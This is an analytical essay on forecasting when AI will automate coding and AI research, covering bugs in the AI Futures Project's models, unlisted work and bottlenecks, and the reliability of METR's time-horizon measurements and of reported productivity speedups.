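Some criticisms concerned the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. They defended adjusting the curve by judgment but agreed that they should have explained this more clearly. When titotal argued that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, they "basically" agreed and said this was partly because they had too little time.

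The parts also didn't fit together. In 45% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Yet to estimate the engineering gap, he assumed that a doubling would still take three months at that point. With his other median values, the time horizon would already have doubled about five times since AI matched the best experts on RE-Bench, and a doubling would take only 1.8 months. The reply says this inconsistency "might be true". A forecaster who estimates each part separately can easily assume different things about the same future.

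The most serious mistake was in the calculation of how much AI would speed up its own development. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast as normal, when Lifland had intended 1.87, because it averaged the speeds on a log scale instead of averaging only the part above normal speed. Applied to earlier years, the formula implied that AI tools had made research slower than it would have been without them. The forecasters said they would have noticed the error if they had tested the model on past years before publishing it.

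Fixing that bug alone delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months in their other model, which extended the time-horizon trend. All the corrections together moved that model's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The benchmarks-and-gaps median had already moved by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030, in Lifland's May 2025 update. The biggest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

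These corrections were larger than many of the disagreements about individual gaps. They fixed errors in how the model combined its parts, though the forecasters had avoided the best-known error of this kind, which is adding medians.

The main unresolved dispute was about the accelerating trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

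4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, even without any speedup from AI research tools. The starting point makes no difference, and titotal objected that the model would give the same date for AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of work. The forecasters replied that anyone starting from a much shorter time horizon should also assume a slower first doubling. They kept the accelerating trend and said they should have given it more than 45% of the weight.

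Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, by METR's definition. If AI can get that good, the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They also think that the skills for very long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over between projects better than specialized knowledge does. Neither argument shows that the acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right figure. They agreed with titotal that the recent speedup in the trend was not strong evidence for faster-than-exponential growth.

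The dispute over the shape of the curve matters much less for the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which used the trend for only about five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, five take 15 months at a steady pace and about 12 if each is 10% shorter than the last. The time-horizon model needed many more doublings, so the shape affected its forecast much more.

More broadly, titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on models without strong conceptual support or testing against data, and that this model was too complicated for so few data points. The forecasters answered that leaving a factor out would only mean adjusting for it by intuition, and that they preferred a model plus "vibes" to vibes alone. That is a fair defense of publishing the model, since other people could find its mistakes only because the forecasters wrote down their assumptions and shared the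 code. But it gives little reason to trust the model's dates, which moved by more than a year when those mistakes were found.

The group's AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, replaced both earlier models. It extends the time-horizon trend and leaves out RE-Bench. Users can add a single, undivided gap between the required time horizon and an automated coder. Using one gap makes double counting less likely, but a single guess for the whole gap may be no more accurate than the separate guesses it replaced.

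## Allowing for work that nobody listed

Even if a forecaster combines the parts of an estimate perfectly, the total covers only the parts on the list. It leaves out unknown unknowns, the work and obstacles the forecaster didn't think of. Lifland tried to allow for them with 5.5 months for "other gaps". But forecasters can also overlook things that make the work go faster, and in late 2026 that seems to have been the bigger problem.

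### Forgotten work in software

Suppose a team is adding card payments to an online shop and estimates 100 hours for a payment page, a link to the bank and some tests. Those tasks take 110 hours. The team also spends 15 hours on refunds and on converting old orders, which nobody had thought of. The payment page sends prices in cents but the bank link needs them in dollars, so making the two work together takes five hours. Rewriting code that a reviewer rejected takes ten. Then the shop's owner asks for gift cards, which take another ten. The job takes 150 hours in total, and only ten of the extra 50 came from the tasks on the list.

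Surveys of software overruns mostly report totals, which don't show how much of the excess was unlisted work. In the Norwegian project with the 50% overrun, about four-fifths of the excess came from features the customer had added, which gives a rough idea of the share. Late requirements are easier to count than forgotten tasks because somebody has to request late requirements.

One remedy is a checklist from earlier projects, but judging by the experiments on unpacking, it helps only if it includes things people would otherwise forget. A team's best checklist is therefore probably a record of what it forgot last time, and nobody has such a record for automating AI research.

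The other remedy is a reserve, which is extra time not assigned to any particular task. At the Norwegian company, buffers turned an overrun of about 10% into an underrun of 8%, so they must have added about 20% to the estimates, roughly twice what the projects needed on average. A reserve of that size would still be too small for the one IT project in nine that cost more than twice its estimate in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data. People also use reserves for other things, as the Brazilian team leaders did.

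### Newman's two projects

A longer list won't help if some of the work can't be listed at all. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, makes this argument in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. A programmer who finishes one part of a project learns a little more about the code and the problem. Twenty such small discoveries can lead to a new design for the whole project. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, the project keeps the code without what the agents learned from writing it.

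Newman compares two projects. The first, Google Docs, began in 2005 as Writely, which three people built in about four months, or one person-year. They fixed problems as they came up, put off many others, and could keep the whole system in their heads.

Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011, took dozens of engineers, ten years and about 100 person-years. Its product searched huge volumes of log data to find faults in web applications, and it ran on thousands of servers. Engineers could not have kept up with the product's own faults by fixing them one at a time, so they had to look for single changes that would prevent a whole category of faults. Midway through, the largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was handling data quickly and cheaply, and it spent several years building on that. This had been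 a minor detail of the original idea. A task list written in 2011 would probably not have included any of this work.

Newman thinks the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr, so an AI that masters one-year projects may still struggle with larger ones. The AI Futures Project expects planning skills to carry over more easily. Newman's evidence, one engineer's memory of two projects, is enough to show that people have to learn new skills for large projects, but AI systems may not learn in the same order.

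Newman concludes that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can handle projects of 100 person-years. In late 2025, when Newman was writing, the best AI systems had a time horizon of about two hours. Reaching 100 person-years from there takes about 16 doublings, which would end in early 2035 if each takes seven months and in the early 2030s if each takes four. The date depends heavily on the threshold. Kokotajlo requires a time horizon of one year for an automated coder, and going from one year to 100 takes 6.6 more doublings, or a little over two years at the faster rate.

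One reader, who does research on language models, replied that the threshold was too high for AI research because, in their experience, an average project lasts three or four months and even major ones rarely last more than nine. The reader expected AI to manage, by 2028, a project that would take two or three researchers three to six months, which is 6 to 18 person-months. The trend since then is consistent with that forecast. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Getting from there to 6 to 18 person-months takes six to eight doublings, which would be complete in 2028 if each took four months. However, this time horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is low for a project of that size.

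But AI research projects may be getting larger. Newman quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who recalls that one or two people used to manage processes that now need whole teams. Lambert's own job is now to predict what will block the work and get resources to fix it. I find the reader's reply convincing for a single research project, but an automated coder would also have to maintain the software that all of a company's projects share, and that sounds more like Scalyr.

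### Judgment in AI research

Predicting what will block a project takes judgment, which is hard to test. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that require judgment in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review account, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

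The models are improving, however. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. A year earlier, the rating was "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. Two ratings on such a coarse scale aren't enough to estimate a rate of progress, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. One reason to expect slower progress is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That works well when a computer can check the answer, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

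AI performance is also uneven on work that researchers have already written down as tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its agents handled its own researchers' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a project needed one such check and one such coding task, and the results were independent, agents would finish both about 20% of the time.

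*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to estimate how far benchmarks overstate performance on real work. The estimated time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long on METR's tasks as on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Redwood Research had estimated a gap of only two or three times. Naam inferred the METR horizons from general capability scores, so the 33-fold figure is rough. Naam also found that the gap was growing, and if that is right, any fixed allowance will eventually be too small.

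*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) estimates how much slow progress in judgment could delay AGI. It adapts the AI Futures Project's latest model and separates two kinds of research taste. One is skill at making small experiments work at full scale, which a company can measure and train. The other is skill at telling whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, AGI as the project defines it arrives in June 2027. If the harder skill improves at a sixth of that rate, AGI arrives in February 2029. Counting from November 2026, the wait grows from 7 months to 27. The slower rate is an assumption, but it shows how one overlooked skill could cause a longer delay than any ordinary reserve would cover.

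### Writing code and finishing software

Work that AI doesn't speed up can hold back the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, before AI tools were as widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

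| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from the earlier steps and human effort at the next, which is low and means that one cannot easily replace the other. For illustration, suppose the two matter equally at some step and the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same. Output then rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by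 only 26%.

The study also found that developers were launching more new apps on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

I would not apply the 30% directly to an AI company. The study relies mostly on public code, leaves out companies' internal software and measures quality only indirectly. A researcher can also learn from an experiment without releasing anything to customers. The study's more general lesson is that output at an early step, such as lines of code, is a poor guide to how much faster the whole process has become.

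### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula relates the speed of one part to the speed of the whole. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*).

If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour job ten times as fast, those 90 hours shrink to nine and the other ten stay the same. The job then takes 19 hours, a speedup of about 5.3x. But if the forecaster forgot 20 hours of work that AI can't speed up, the job really takes 120 hours without AI and 39 with it, so the speedup is only about 3.1x.

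| Share of work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

The usual reply is that the share left to people keeps shrinking, and the table partly supports this. When AI is 100 times as fast, raising its share from 90% to 99% makes the whole job more than five times faster again. Once AI can do everything, the limit disappears. Companies can also skip slow steps, such as reviewing code they will use for one experiment and then delete. The formula therefore shows the limits of partial automation, but not how long the last few percent will take to automate, which a forecast of an automated coder needs.

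AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which is another bottleneck. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments, since research has many potential bottlenecks. Cotra estimated how large these might be at Anthropic, where METR had estimated that progress was about twice its historical rate. Algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithmic progress may have to be two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so on these assumptions Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes about a tenfold speedup in labor.

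A doubling is still more than some people thought possible. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that growth in computing power had not sped up, so if computing power were a strict bottleneck, faster researchers should have made little difference. Davidson considers the strict bottleneck view refuted but still finds it plausible that computing power will become the limit later. The case against the strict view depends on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders mostly can't check, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative.

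### How forecasters allow for omissions

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their models' results for things the models leave out. In April 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, which lengthened the 44-month wait by 13 to 24 months, or 30 to 55%. This was in addition to the time the model already included for "other gaps".

The allowance soon looked wise, because by May the model's own median had also moved to 2030. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to right than 2028. But the allowance had mostly covered errors in the model. Possible errors are a good reason to add time to the results of a new, untested model, but that reason weakens as people check the model. Lifland and colleagues explain in their August 2026 update that Lifland planned a smaller allowance for the newer model because they had tested it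 better.

In the same update, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This is better than adding a fixed number of months because it leaves a one-in-five chance that something delays the milestone beyond 2035. Kokotajlo made no such allowance and moved the model's date one month earlier, because progress at 75% of the *AI 2027* pace pointed to mid-2027.

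The group had also found that the model left out retraining time. In the model, a company could use a better training method as soon as somebody discovered it, but in practice the company has to train a new AI model first. Adding the retraining time made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. Halstead suspected that other steps were missing too, since real AI research has more stages than any model of it. To allow for them, Halstead gave each simulated run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum between the automated coder and AGI.

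Like the forgotten refunds, retraining is obvious once somebody mentions it, yet a team of specialists missed it. Forecasters have to add an allowance to the stage where the missing work would occur. Retraining affects what happens after the automated coder arrives, so it is no reason to expect the automated coder itself any later.

### When the surprise is faster progress

Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier in April 2026, and since then the forecasters' main surprises have come from progress that was faster than they expected. In August, Halstead gave a 40% chance that the automated coder would arrive after January 2030. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues, including Halstead, all thought that the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would likely arrive in 2027.

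They looked for errors in their model but reached no firm conclusion. In August Halstead had already listed several things the model left out, at least two of which implied earlier dates. The model did not use research taste to predict the automated coder, though early results suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 already matched expert humans at this on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead also expected AI companies to invest more in computing power than the model assumed. Yet the final adjustment moved the automated coder to a later date, partly because of other unknown unknowns.

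Software planners forget work much more often than they overlook shortcuts, so it makes sense for them to always add time. But an AI forecast that extends a trend already includes the usual delays, and something new can speed the trend up as well as slow it down. The AI Futures Project found that events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario in early 2026, but by November AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario.

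One November surprise doesn't justify always subtracting time from forecasts, either. The judgment tasks and OpenAI's uneven results are reasons to think work remains between AI passing tests and AI doing research without people. A fair allowance accounts for both that work and the help AI will give with it.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to pass the hardest coding tests in 12 months and guesses that making it dependable will take another 10 months at today's pace. Adding 30% for unlisted work turns the 10 months into 13. This is a generous allowance, because the usual 30% overrun also includes listed tasks that took longer than expected. If AI also doubles the speed of half of that work, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of 1.33, which reduces the 13 months to 9.75. The total is then 21.75 months, close to the forecaster's original 22. It would be 25 months with only the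 allowance for unlisted work, and 19.5 with only the speedup.

The two adjustments nearly cancel only because of the numbers I chose. If judgment improves as slowly as ronbodkin assumes, the delay could be 20 months instead of three. If the speedup at Anthropic compounds, the last stage could take a fraction of the ten months. There is little evidence on which is more likely, so I would leave the middle of the forecast about where it was and give more probability to much earlier and much later dates.

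## Checking the human task times behind time-horizon forecasts

In the running example, the estimate of 12 months until AI passes the hardest coding tests comes from extending the time-horizon trend. That trend depends on METR's figures for how long people take to do the tasks used to test AI. Some of those figures are guesses, and even the measured ones exclude people who failed. Most of the resulting errors would move a forecast date by only a few months, but errors that grow with task length matter more.

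### From timed tasks to a trend

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR starts by paying people to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. Usually about four people try each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2.5.

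An AI system then tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If a task takes people *t* hours, the AI's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

The fit gives estimates of *h* and β. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. The slope, β, sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* was 12 hours and β was about 0.6, which is a gentle slope. On that curve, the model's chance of success falls from 80% on a task of about 70 minutes to one in three on a task of 40 hours.

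A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

The last step is to plot each system's horizon against its release date and fit a trend. The trend has become steeper. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

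The choice of trend changes the forecast by more than two years. Kwa and colleagues extended the slower trend and expected AI to reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Getting from 27 hours to 167 requires 2.6 doublings. At the latest rate, those would take nine and a half months, so AI would reach such tasks in about September 2027.

### Measured times and guessed times

METR had no usable measurement of how long people take on 29% of the 228 tasks it used until the November update, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those. These estimates are mostly for long tasks, because fewer people agree to try long tasks and fewer succeed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

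In a March 2026 note, METR checked the experts' guesses against tasks that people had later completed under timed conditions. About 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of the true length, so if an expert guesses ten hours, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true length is below 2.5 hours or above 40. A single person's measured time is not much better, with 80% falling within a factor of about three. Under METR's model of the noise, the average of four successful attempts has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.65 of the true length.

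*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticizes both kinds of figure. HCAST is the largest of the three groups of tasks in the set. Nobody METR timed ever completed this contributor's task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor was confident that neither had exaggerated, but did not like having to be trusted. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

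The contributor then dropped every task whose length was a guess and reran the analysis, and the trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that AI systems in early 2025 failed nearly all of those tasks, whether the true length was 10 hours or 20. The result is no longer reassuring, as the contributor warned might happen, because the newest systems now succeed at tasks in the range where METR has to guess the length.

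The measured times can be too low, because METR leaves out failed attempts and stopped most people after about eight hours. Suppose one task takes people one to ten hours and another takes one to 100, with all times in each range equally likely. Under an eight-hour limit, the successful times for both tasks would be spread evenly between one and eight hours, so METR would list both at a geometric mean of about four hours. With unlimited time, the geometric mean would be almost five hours for the first task and almost 40 for the second.

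In a January 2026 note, METR defended leaving out failed attempts, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. They could also drop a task that was going badly and move on to another. Still, if a person works for six hours without finishing, that is evidence of how long the task takes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did adjust task lengths for the human success rate, where that rate was known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), taking failed attempts into account raised time horizons by 28 to 47%.

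Other choices make METR's times too long. The people it pays have never seen the code, so they need longer than someone who works with it every day, and METR thinks top engineers at AI companies would be faster still. A task listed at two hours therefore reflects a new contractor's time more than that of the engineer an automated coder would replace.

### Converting errors into months

If every task length is wrong by the same factor *k*, the growth rate stays the same and the date at which AI reaches a given horizon moves by

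3.6 × log₂(*k*) months.

If people need twice as long as METR recorded, AI's true horizons are also twice as long, and the forecast date comes 3.6 months sooner. Halving the recorded times would delay it by the same amount. Applying the usual 30% software overrun to every task would move the date only about six weeks earlier. The table applies the same formula to the corrections that METR and others have tried.

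| Correction | Change in 50% time horizon | Shift in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28 to 47% longer | 1.3 to 2 months earlier |
| Use the ordinary average of human times | About 25% longer | 1.2 months earlier |
| Remove noise in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | About 36% shorter | 2.3 months later |
| Use another reasonable curve (recent models) | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.2 months later |
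| Drop the tasks that are public (Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 2.7 months later |
| Assume an error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 4.3 months either way |

The noise correction addresses random errors in the listed task times, which don't cancel out at the top of the range. The tasks with the longest listed times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated by chance, so a system that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns that the method is very uncertain and could not rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

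The choice of curve can make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not actually done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

The corrections overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't add them up. The corrections for Opus 4.6 also come from the older tasks, which had become too easy to measure the best systems well. By May 2026, METR was labelling any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

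METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the latest growth rate, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about a year. A trend fitted to many systems is steadier than the estimate for any one of them, but a forecaster who starts from the newest system's horizon takes on most of the uncertainty in that estimate.

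### Errors that grow with task length

If the human task times are wrong by the same factor at every task length, the forecast date shifts by a fixed amount. If the error grows with task length, the doubling time is also wrong, and the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

Suppose METR's recorded time, in hours, equals the true time raised to the power 0.9. METR would be right about a one-hour task but would list a 10-hour task at 7.9 hours and a 100-hour task at 63 hours. Each time the recorded horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1 / 0.9), or 2.16. A recorded doubling time of 3.6 months therefore corresponds to a true doubling time of 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 months. With a power of 1.1, METR would overstate the time long tasks take, and the true doubling time would be 3.96 months. The table starts from a recorded horizon of 27 hours.

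| Recorded time | True doubling time | Wait for a true horizon of one working month | Wait for one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True time to the power 0.9 | 3.24 months | 6.8 months | 18 months |
| True time | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| True time to the power 1.1 | 3.96 months | 12 months | 26 months |

The software record somewhat supports a power below one, since most surveys found worse overruns on larger projects. The larger half of the Norwegian projects overran by 52% and the smaller half by 30%. If the larger projects took ten times as much effort as the smaller ones, which is only a guess, these overruns correspond to a power of about 0.93.

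This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on whether researchers measure a project's size by its actual or its estimated effort. Ten projects might each be estimated at 100 hours, with five taking 70 hours and five taking 150. If size means actual effort, the large projects overran by 50% and the small ones came in 30% under, even though all ten had the same estimate. Measuring size by the estimate can create the opposite pattern, because projects with inflated estimates then count as large.

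METR's experts are guessing how long other people will take, so the planning fallacy gives little reason to assume that their guesses are too short.

The task contributor suspected the reverse. The eight-hour limit makes measured tasks look too short, and the payments could make guessed tasks look too long. Since the guessed tasks are mostly the long ones, the two errors together would make AI progress look faster than it is. Noise at the top of the range has the same effect. But ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks. Their quick times would make those tasks look too short and make AI progress look slower than it is. Testing this would take data that METR has not released, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

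The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler could test, which corresponds roughly to powers between 0.9 and 1.1. For a horizon of one working year, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by about four months, much the same as a constant error of a factor of two.

Errors in the human task times are unlikely to change the long-run doubling time much, because METR's tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours. Forecasts based on the recent, faster trend are much more sensitive to these errors. The January note credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent speedup of 2025.

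By a rough calculation, the noise correction changes the recent trend more than the longer one. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.1 months. The correction reduces the 12 hours to 7.6 and lengthens the doubling time to 3.8 months, an increase of over 20%. But measured from GPT-2 in 2019, which could manage tasks of perhaps two seconds, the doubling time rises only from 5.8 months to 6.1. The recent trend has still been a better guide than the longer one, but forecasters should be less sure of its exact rate.

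Nguyen and Fithian raise another problem, which would remain even if METR knew every human time exactly. Using results from 26 AI systems, they estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A system could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

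When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, their predictions on tasks held back from the analysis improved on all 12 of their measures. The adjustment mostly changed the estimates for older systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and when they plotted a general measure of ability instead, they got almost the same chart as METR's.

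The frontier passed the flat stretch long ago, but there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks. If month-long tasks are unusually hard for AI, horizons will grow more slowly there even if the systems keep improving at the same pace. The older tasks can't settle this because none takes longer than 30 hours. A forecast of month-long horizons assumes that a pattern found in tasks of up to about a day continues for tasks 20 times as long.

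### Which horizon is long enough

Forecasters disagree much more about the horizon an automated coder needs than about how long METR's tasks take. The table shows when AI would reach several possible thresholds if the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Required horizon | Working hours | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
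| One year | 2,000 | 22 months | October 2028 |
| Three years | 6,000 | 28 months | March 2029 |
| 100 years | 200,000 | 46 months | September 2030 |

The forecast dates span three years, while the largest correction to the task times moved a date by 4.3 months. The one-year and three-year thresholds come from Kokotajlo and the 100-year threshold comes from Newman, and none of them is based on data.

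Kokotajlo's thresholds are for 80% success, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, requiring 80% success adds about 12 months to every row. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder much sooner than these calculations imply, partly because he thinks horizons will double faster over time.

It is unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. We can't tell from the tasks behind the trend, because none involves a conversation with a person. Most projects that last months require teamwork and the kind of judgment that METR has only begun to test. They may also require abilities in which AI is much weaker. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on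 seeing the screen than on software tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with people directly instead of requiring a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A curve fitted to METR's human attempts puts their chance of success at 22% on a 16-hour task and about 3% on a month-long one, so requiring 50% holds AI to a higher standard than the people it would replace. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the people in METR's data on tasks of up to 4.5 hours.

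By this measure, AI's time horizon doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8 over the same period. A curve in which the doublings speed up fitted the data even better. On that curve, AI would overtake people at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if properly motivated people would succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks.

Those dates depend on the weakest part of METR's data. METR set out to measure how long successful attempts take, not how often people succeed, and many of the failed attempts were by people who gave up to work on something else. The 3% is also an extrapolation from tasks of less than a day. The real rate for month-long projects is probably higher, since employees can ask colleagues for help or take an extra week, and few companies would keep a team that finished so few of its projects. The comparison is a good argument against treating 50% or 80% as human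 level, but it doesn't establish a better threshold.

Even a well-chosen threshold would not show how much AI speeds up research before reaching that threshold. METR notes that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work AI can take over, because a system that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. To turn a horizon into a speedup, METR would need records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand. Partly for this reason, some forecasters prefer to start from uplift.

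## Checking reported speedups from AI tools

Forecasting from uplift avoids having to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. But it still relies on effort estimates, because a reported speedup compares the time the work took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI.

When METR tested reported speedups in 2025, they were too high. The record of software overruns suggests the opposite error, because people tend to underestimate how long work will take, including how long it would have taken without AI. With the usual 30% overrun, a reported 2x speedup would be 2.6x.

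### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

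Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the trial could not measure the speedup on any single task. But it assigned tasks to the two groups at random, so the average time for tasks done without AI is a fair estimate of how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it. The programmers reported their own times, though they did so for each task and usually recorded their screens.

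Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside economists predicted a 39% cut and outside machine-learning experts 38%, even though METR described the trial to them in detail and offered up to $50 for an accurate prediction.

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes by hand and took 119 with AI, but the programmer believed AI had saved 20%. If the programmer knew the work had taken 119 minutes, they must have thought it would take 149 by hand. That guess is almost 50% too long, whereas software estimates are usually too short. Alternatively, the programmer guessed the 100 minutes correctly but remembered the work with AI as taking 80. People in Roy and Christenfeld's experiments remembered tasks as shorter than they were, which makes the second explanation plausible,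 but the trial can't show which is correct.

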